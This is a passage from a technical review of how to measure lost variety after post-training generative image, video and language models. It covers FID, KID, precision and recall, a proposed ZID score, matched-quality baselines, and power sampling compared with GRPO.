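An evaluator who compares a post-trained model only with real data may blame post-training for low variance that was already present in the base model. Chen compared BigGAN, which had no post-training, with ImageNet photographs from the same ten categories. The features of BigGAN's images had only 82 per cent of the total variance of the photographs' features, even with truncation (which keeps images close to the generator's average output) turned off.

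Comparing with the original model avoids this, but it needs a baseline, because two sets of outputs from the same model don't match perfectly. For two independent sets of faces from StyleGAN2, Chen found a precision of 0.82 and a recall of 0.75. Under strong truncation, precision rose to 0.96 and recall fell to 0.22. The loss of variety should therefore be measured from a recall of 0.75 rather than 1.

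When choosing a second encoder, Passaro and colleagues disregard any comparison made with an encoder that a method used in its reward, or with a close relative of that encoder. This guards against training that exploits a particular encoder's features, but not against unsuitable reference data. When Lee and Pak switched from Inception to DINOv2, the effect of extra denoising steps still depended on the dataset.

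### Too narrow or too wide?

FID can be the same for two opposite failures. Chen varied the guidance of DiT, another ImageNet generator, and compared 500 pictures per category with real photographs. These are the results for one category:

| Guidance scale | FID | Precision | Recall | ZID's signed readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 121.0 | 0.41 | 0.73 | +44.7 |
| 2 | 76.4 | 0.69 | 0.54 | −5.9 |
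| 4 | 92.0 | 0.81 | 0.34 | −71.5 |
| 8 | 121.3 | 0.77 | 0.11 | −128.3 |

At a scale of 1, most pictures lie outside the region that real photographs occupy, while at a scale of 8, most lie inside it but cover only a small part of it. Precision and recall together distinguish the two cases. In another category, precision at a scale of 8 was high, at 0.89, but recall was only 0.025.

The last column comes from ZID, the Z-resolved Integrated Diagnostic, which Chen proposes as a better test. It compares how similar the images are within the reference set and within the generated set. Suppose the sets are equally large, and the average similarity is 0.40 among the reference images, 0.60 among the generated ones and 0.48 between the sets. If the labels "reference" and "generated" are shuffled, the average within each set is about 0.49. The average similarity is therefore 0.09 lower than chance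 among the reference images and 0.11 higher among the generated ones, so the generated set is too narrow.

If the generated set has shifted without narrowing, the average similarity within each set is higher than it would be after shuffling the two sets together. For example, if similarities average 0.50 within each set and 0.40 between them, shuffled sets would average 0.45, and both original sets would exceed that by 0.05. A kernel distance such as KID depends on the sum of these two deviations, which is 0.10 for the shift but only 0.02 in the narrowing example, where the deviations nearly cancel. The difference between the deviations is 0.20 for the narrowing and zero for the shift.

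ZID keeps both quantities. Let $R$ be the total similarity among the $m$ reference images and $G$ the total among the $n$ generated ones. The sum, adjusted for the sizes of the sets, and the difference are

$$W = \frac{R}{m-1} + \frac{G}{n-1} \quad\text{and}\quad D = R - G.$$

Chen subtracts from each its average under shuffled labels and divides by its standard deviation. Doing this for three measures of similarity gives six numbers. Two of the measures decline with distance at different rates, and the third uses the ranks of nearest neighbours. Each number becomes a tail probability under a normal curve, and with these sorted as $r_{(1)} \le \dots \le r_{(6)}$ the score is

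$$S = -\log \min\Big(1,\ \min_i \frac{6\,r_{(i)}}{i}\Big).$$

One strong signal is enough to raise the score, and the other five can't cancel it. To get a p-value, Chen shuffles the labels $B$ times, recomputes the whole score each time, and counts how many shuffled scores are at least as high as the real one:

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{count}}{B + 1}.$$

The signed readout uses only the three values of $D$. A negative sign means too little spread, and a positive sign means too much. Chen reports a direction only if the three values are jointly significant and the individually large ones agree in sign. For the noise images with a low FID, the large values disagreed in sign, so ZID detected the difference but gave no direction.

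In the guidance experiment, all six categories had too much spread at a scale of 1 and too little at 2, 4 and 8. On average, the closest match by both FID and ZID was at 2, so even the best available setting can be labelled "too little spread". The p-value was 0.002 in every comparison, the lowest possible with 499 shuffles. It shows only that the pictures can be distinguished from photographs, which is probably true of nearly every generator, so the size and sign of the readout are more useful.

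### How often do FID and KID miss a loss of spread?

Chen altered the features of real CIFAR-10 images in known ways and recorded the percentage of times each metric detected the change. Each set had 200 images, and the false-alarm rate was 5 per cent.

| Change | FID | KID | Recall | Coverage | ZID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread reduced by 5% | 8 | 6 | 68 | 18 | 97 |
| Random noise added | 7 | 7 | 26 | 39 | 68 |
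| Mean shifted | 67 | 97 | 5 | 10 | 91 |
| Two of ten categories removed | 93 | 88 | 10 | 86 | 85 |

FID and KID detected the reduced spread hardly more often than chance. FID can even improve as the spread shrinks. Chen paired 100 mildly shrunken sets with 100 severely shrunken ones, and FID was worse for the severe set in only 27 pairs. In a simulation with 100 features and 100 samples per set, KID detected reductions of 5 to 25 per cent less than a quarter of the time. Even with 1,000 samples, FID detected a 5 per cent reduction only three times in four.

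The uniform reduction, which Chen calls "collapse", pulls every image towards the average without removing any kind of image. Removing whole categories is closer to mode collapse, and FID detected that slightly better than ZID did. An evaluator who already suspects that whole categories are missing therefore gains little by replacing FID with ZID. ZID's advantage is that it detected all four changes reasonably often.

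### Variety for one prompt and over all prompts

If variety is the total variance of the features, and each prompt has the same number of outputs, the pooled figure splits exactly into two parts:

$$V_{\text{pooled}} = V_{\text{within prompts}} + V_{\text{between prompts}}.$$

Suppose a feature is +1 for photographs and −1 for watercolours, and the original model makes half of each for every prompt. The variance is 1 within prompts and 0 between them. After training, the model makes only photographs for half of the prompts and only watercolours for the other half, so the variance is 0 within prompts and 1 between them. The pooled variance is still 1, and the pooled Fréchet distance between the original and trained models is 0, but a user who asks for ten pictures of a lighthouse now gets either all photographs or all watercolours.

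The two figures also differ in real models. Sumita, Iwata and Tanaka (2026), in *Controlling the Diversity–Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models*, note that Kirk and colleagues found a smaller loss of variety after RLHF across prompts than within a single prompt. They also cite Guo and colleagues, who compared answers to different prompts and found that tuned models varied more than base models in wording but less in meaning.

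A severe enough collapse reduces variety both within prompts and between them. *ProxT2I* (2025) reports that an image model trained on an aesthetic score eventually produced virtually identical pictures for every prompt. If pooled variety falls while variety within prompts holds steady, the outputs for different prompts have become more alike, which can happen when the prompt has less influence on the output.

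### The original model at the same quality

Comparing a model before and after post-training mixes changes in quality with changes in variety. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) found that the base version of Llama-3-8B gave 3.15 times as many distinct kinds of answer as the tuned version, while the tuned version's quality score was 5.95 times as high. With such a gap in quality, the comparison cannot show how much of the lost variety was worth keeping.

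A matched comparison first requires raising the original model's average output quality to the tuned model's without further training. This can be done with stronger guidance for images or a lower temperature for text. Best-of-$n$ selection, which generates $n$ outputs and keeps the one with the highest score, works for both.

In the lighthouse example, best-of-three selection from the original model returns a watercolour only if all three pictures are watercolours, so 87.5 per cent of the results are photographs and the mean reward is 0.988. Both figures are practically the same as for the model trained with $\beta = 0.05$. Selection doesn't change the original model, so the same loss of watercolours occurs at this level of reward without any forgetting. With only these two kinds of picture, the mean reward determines the share of each, so any method that reached 0.988 would produce equally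 few watercolours.

Now suppose that half of the original's photographs show the lighthouse by day and half by night, and that both kinds score 1.0. Best-of-three selection keeps them equally common. A tuned model that makes 87.5 per cent day photographs, 12.5 per cent watercolours and no night photographs has the same mean reward as selection. The effective number of kinds falls from 2.83 to 2.67 after selection, but to 1.46 after training. Only the gap between 2.67 and 1.46 is due to how the model was trained. A loss that also appears under selection is strong but not conclusive evidence of a necessary trade-off, because real outputs have far more than three kinds and selection may not be the way to raise quality that loses the least diversity.

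Passaro and colleagues compare tuned models at the same reward. Liu and colleagues compare both variety at equal reward and reward at equal variety. Because no two checkpoints match exactly, they choose DRIFT checkpoints that slightly exceed the rival on the matched quantity, which makes the reported gain a conservative estimate. These comparisons show that some methods lose less variety than others, but not how much the original model would lose at the same reward. For GenEval, one could measure the variety among only the original model's correct pictures, leaving out prompts on which it never succeeds.

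### Can sampling alone match a trained language model?

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, raised a base model's accuracy by sampling from a sharpened version of its own distribution, $p_{\text{ref}}(x)^{\alpha}$ with $\alpha = 4$. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) shows that such a distribution is also the optimum of KL-regularised reinforcement learning when the reward is the model's own log-probability, with $\alpha = 1 + 1/\beta$ in the notation used earlier. Sharpening is a natural comparison because it amplifies the model's existing preferences without adding information about which answers are correct.

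This differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens each token's distribution separately. Suppose one opening has a probability of 0.44 and leads to a single answer, while another has 0.56 and leads to two answers with 0.28 each. Squaring and renormalising the probabilities of whole answers raises the first opening's probability to 0.55, whereas doing the same to the probabilities of the openings lowers it to 0.38.

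On MATH500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 49.6 per cent with ordinary sampling, 69.0 at low temperature, 74.8 with sharpening and 78.5 after GRPO. At large $k$, the sharpened model's pass@k matched the base model's, while GRPO's levelled off below it. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) reports a similar pattern up to $k = 16$. Sharpening can therefore provide most of GRPO's accuracy gain on these problems without the loss of coverage, though it scored 3.7 points lower and generated nearly nine times as many tokens.

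The approach doesn't always work. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that the same sampler raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on MATH-500 from 71.1 to only 73.5 per cent, compared with 84.4 per cent after reinforcement learning. On the harder AIME problems, the sampler did no better overall than always choosing the most probable token. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) found that sharpening beats low-temperature sampling only when the base model already suits the task reasonably well, which could explain the difference.

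Zhang and colleagues got closer to a match by combining the two models. The base model writes the answer, but wherever the two models disagree on the most probable next token, the decoder uses the trained model's choice. This replaces about 4 per cent of tokens. As a control, they mixed whole answers, taking 92 per cent from the trained model and the rest from the base model.

| 120 AIME problems | pass@1 | pass@256 |
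|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3 | 61.6 |
| Trained model | 19.8 | 61.4 |
| Mixture of whole answers | 19.0 | 61.5 |
| Token-by-token combination | 19.0 | 67.5 |

At equal pass@1, the combination solved 6.05 points more problems than the mixture, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.93 to 10.98. The trained model's accuracy therefore does not require its narrower coverage. But the combination runs both models at every token, and its lead over the base model could still be due to chance.

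The size of the narrowing depended on whether openings or final answers were counted. Among 16 responses to a problem, the average number of different openings fell from 15.6 in the base model to 3.2 in the trained one, but the average number of different final answers fell only from 9.4 to 8.0.

Prompt format can also make a score-based match between base and tuned models misleading. In Sumita and colleagues' experiments, the tuned version of Qwen 2.5 scored below its base version on translation and summarisation, probably because the researchers gave both models plain text without the chat format. Matching the base model to that score would have meant underestimating the tuned model's quality.

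### Which explanations fit which pattern?

In the table, "distance" is the population-level distance from the reference, and "variety" is the variety among outputs for the same prompt.

| Pattern | Explanations that fit | Measurement that decides | Reported case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality up, distance up, variety down | Collapse, or an unavoidable trade-off | Variety of the original model at the same quality | Image: Stable Diffusion 3.5 trained on GenEval |
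| Quality up, distance up, variety flat | Drift without lost variety | Contribution of each feature direction to the distance | Image: the same model trained on legible text with a variety bonus |
| Quality up, distance up, variety unknown | Collapse, drift or unsuitable reference data | Variety per prompt, then a second reference set | Image: Stable Diffusion 1.5 with extra denoising steps |
| Quality down, distance up, spread up | Damaged or scattered outputs | Precision and recall, or ZID's sign | Image: DiT at a guidance scale of 1 |
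| Quality flat or down, distance down | Training that exploits the encoder | An unused encoder and human ratings | Image: pMF-B with a learned noise pattern |
| Quality up, distance down | Real improvement, or copying | Distance to training and held-out examples | Image: the FD-loss models that people preferred |
| Quality flat, variety down | Collapse, or smaller movements that look like it | Length of each camera path | Video: Wan students distilled with DMD2 |
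| Reward up, movement down | Loss of one attribute, or wider collapse | Variety between clips for the same prompt | Video: Wan trained on HPSv3 |
| pass@1 up, pass@k down | Lost solutions, solutions the model rarely starts, or noise | More samples, then supplied openings | Language: Qwen2.5-7B trained with GRPO |
| pass@1 up, pass@k flat | Greater reliability, or gains that offset losses | Lists of problems gained and lost | Language: Qwen3-4B at $k = 256$ |
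| Quality up, variety of meaning down | Lost ideas, or fewer unusable answers | Variety among usable answers only | Language: stories from Olmo 3 |

The distilled video students had almost the same average quality as their teacher, so comparing them is close to a matched comparison without any adjustment. A gain in quality therefore can't explain the students' loss of visual variety.

### Flaws in the metrics themselves

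Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position: All Current Generative Fidelity and Diversity Metrics are Flawed*, tested six pairs of metrics, including precision and recall, on simple artificial distributions where the right behaviour is known. Every metric failed many of the tests. No diversity metric passed more than seven of the 14 tests of whether a metric responds correctly to a difference.

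The researchers removed nine of ten modes, either one at a time or by making all nine gradually rarer. Recall passed the first test but failed the second, which is closer to what reward training does. Coverage passed both but failed a further test in which the generator also produced new modes. Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020) had proposed coverage in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* because recall is sensitive to outliers and can fail to score two identical distributions as a match.

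In the test named "mode collapse", the generator replaces two separate clusters with one wide cloud that covers both. All six measures of diversity failed this test, but that doesn't show that they overlook a missing mode, because the cloud still covers both modes. More worrying for evaluators, no metric reliably detected a large difference in one dimension among many identical ones. A change confined to one attribute, such as movement in video, could go unnoticed in the same way, so suspected attributes are worth measuring directly.

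The values also changed with dataset size, in many cases even at around 10,000 examples. Räisä and colleagues conclude that these metrics can help rank models but can't show whether a model is good in absolute terms.

Räisä and colleagues answer the objection that artificial distributions are unrealistic by arguing that a metric that fails in simple settings is unlikely to work in complex ones. This is a reasonable warning, but a metric can fail on an artificial shape and still be informative about images, as precision and recall were in the guidance experiment. They accept that imperfect metrics can be useful, and advise computing several suitable ones to see whether the conclusions agree. They did not test FID, KID or mean pairwise distance within a prompt, nor ZID, which appeared later.
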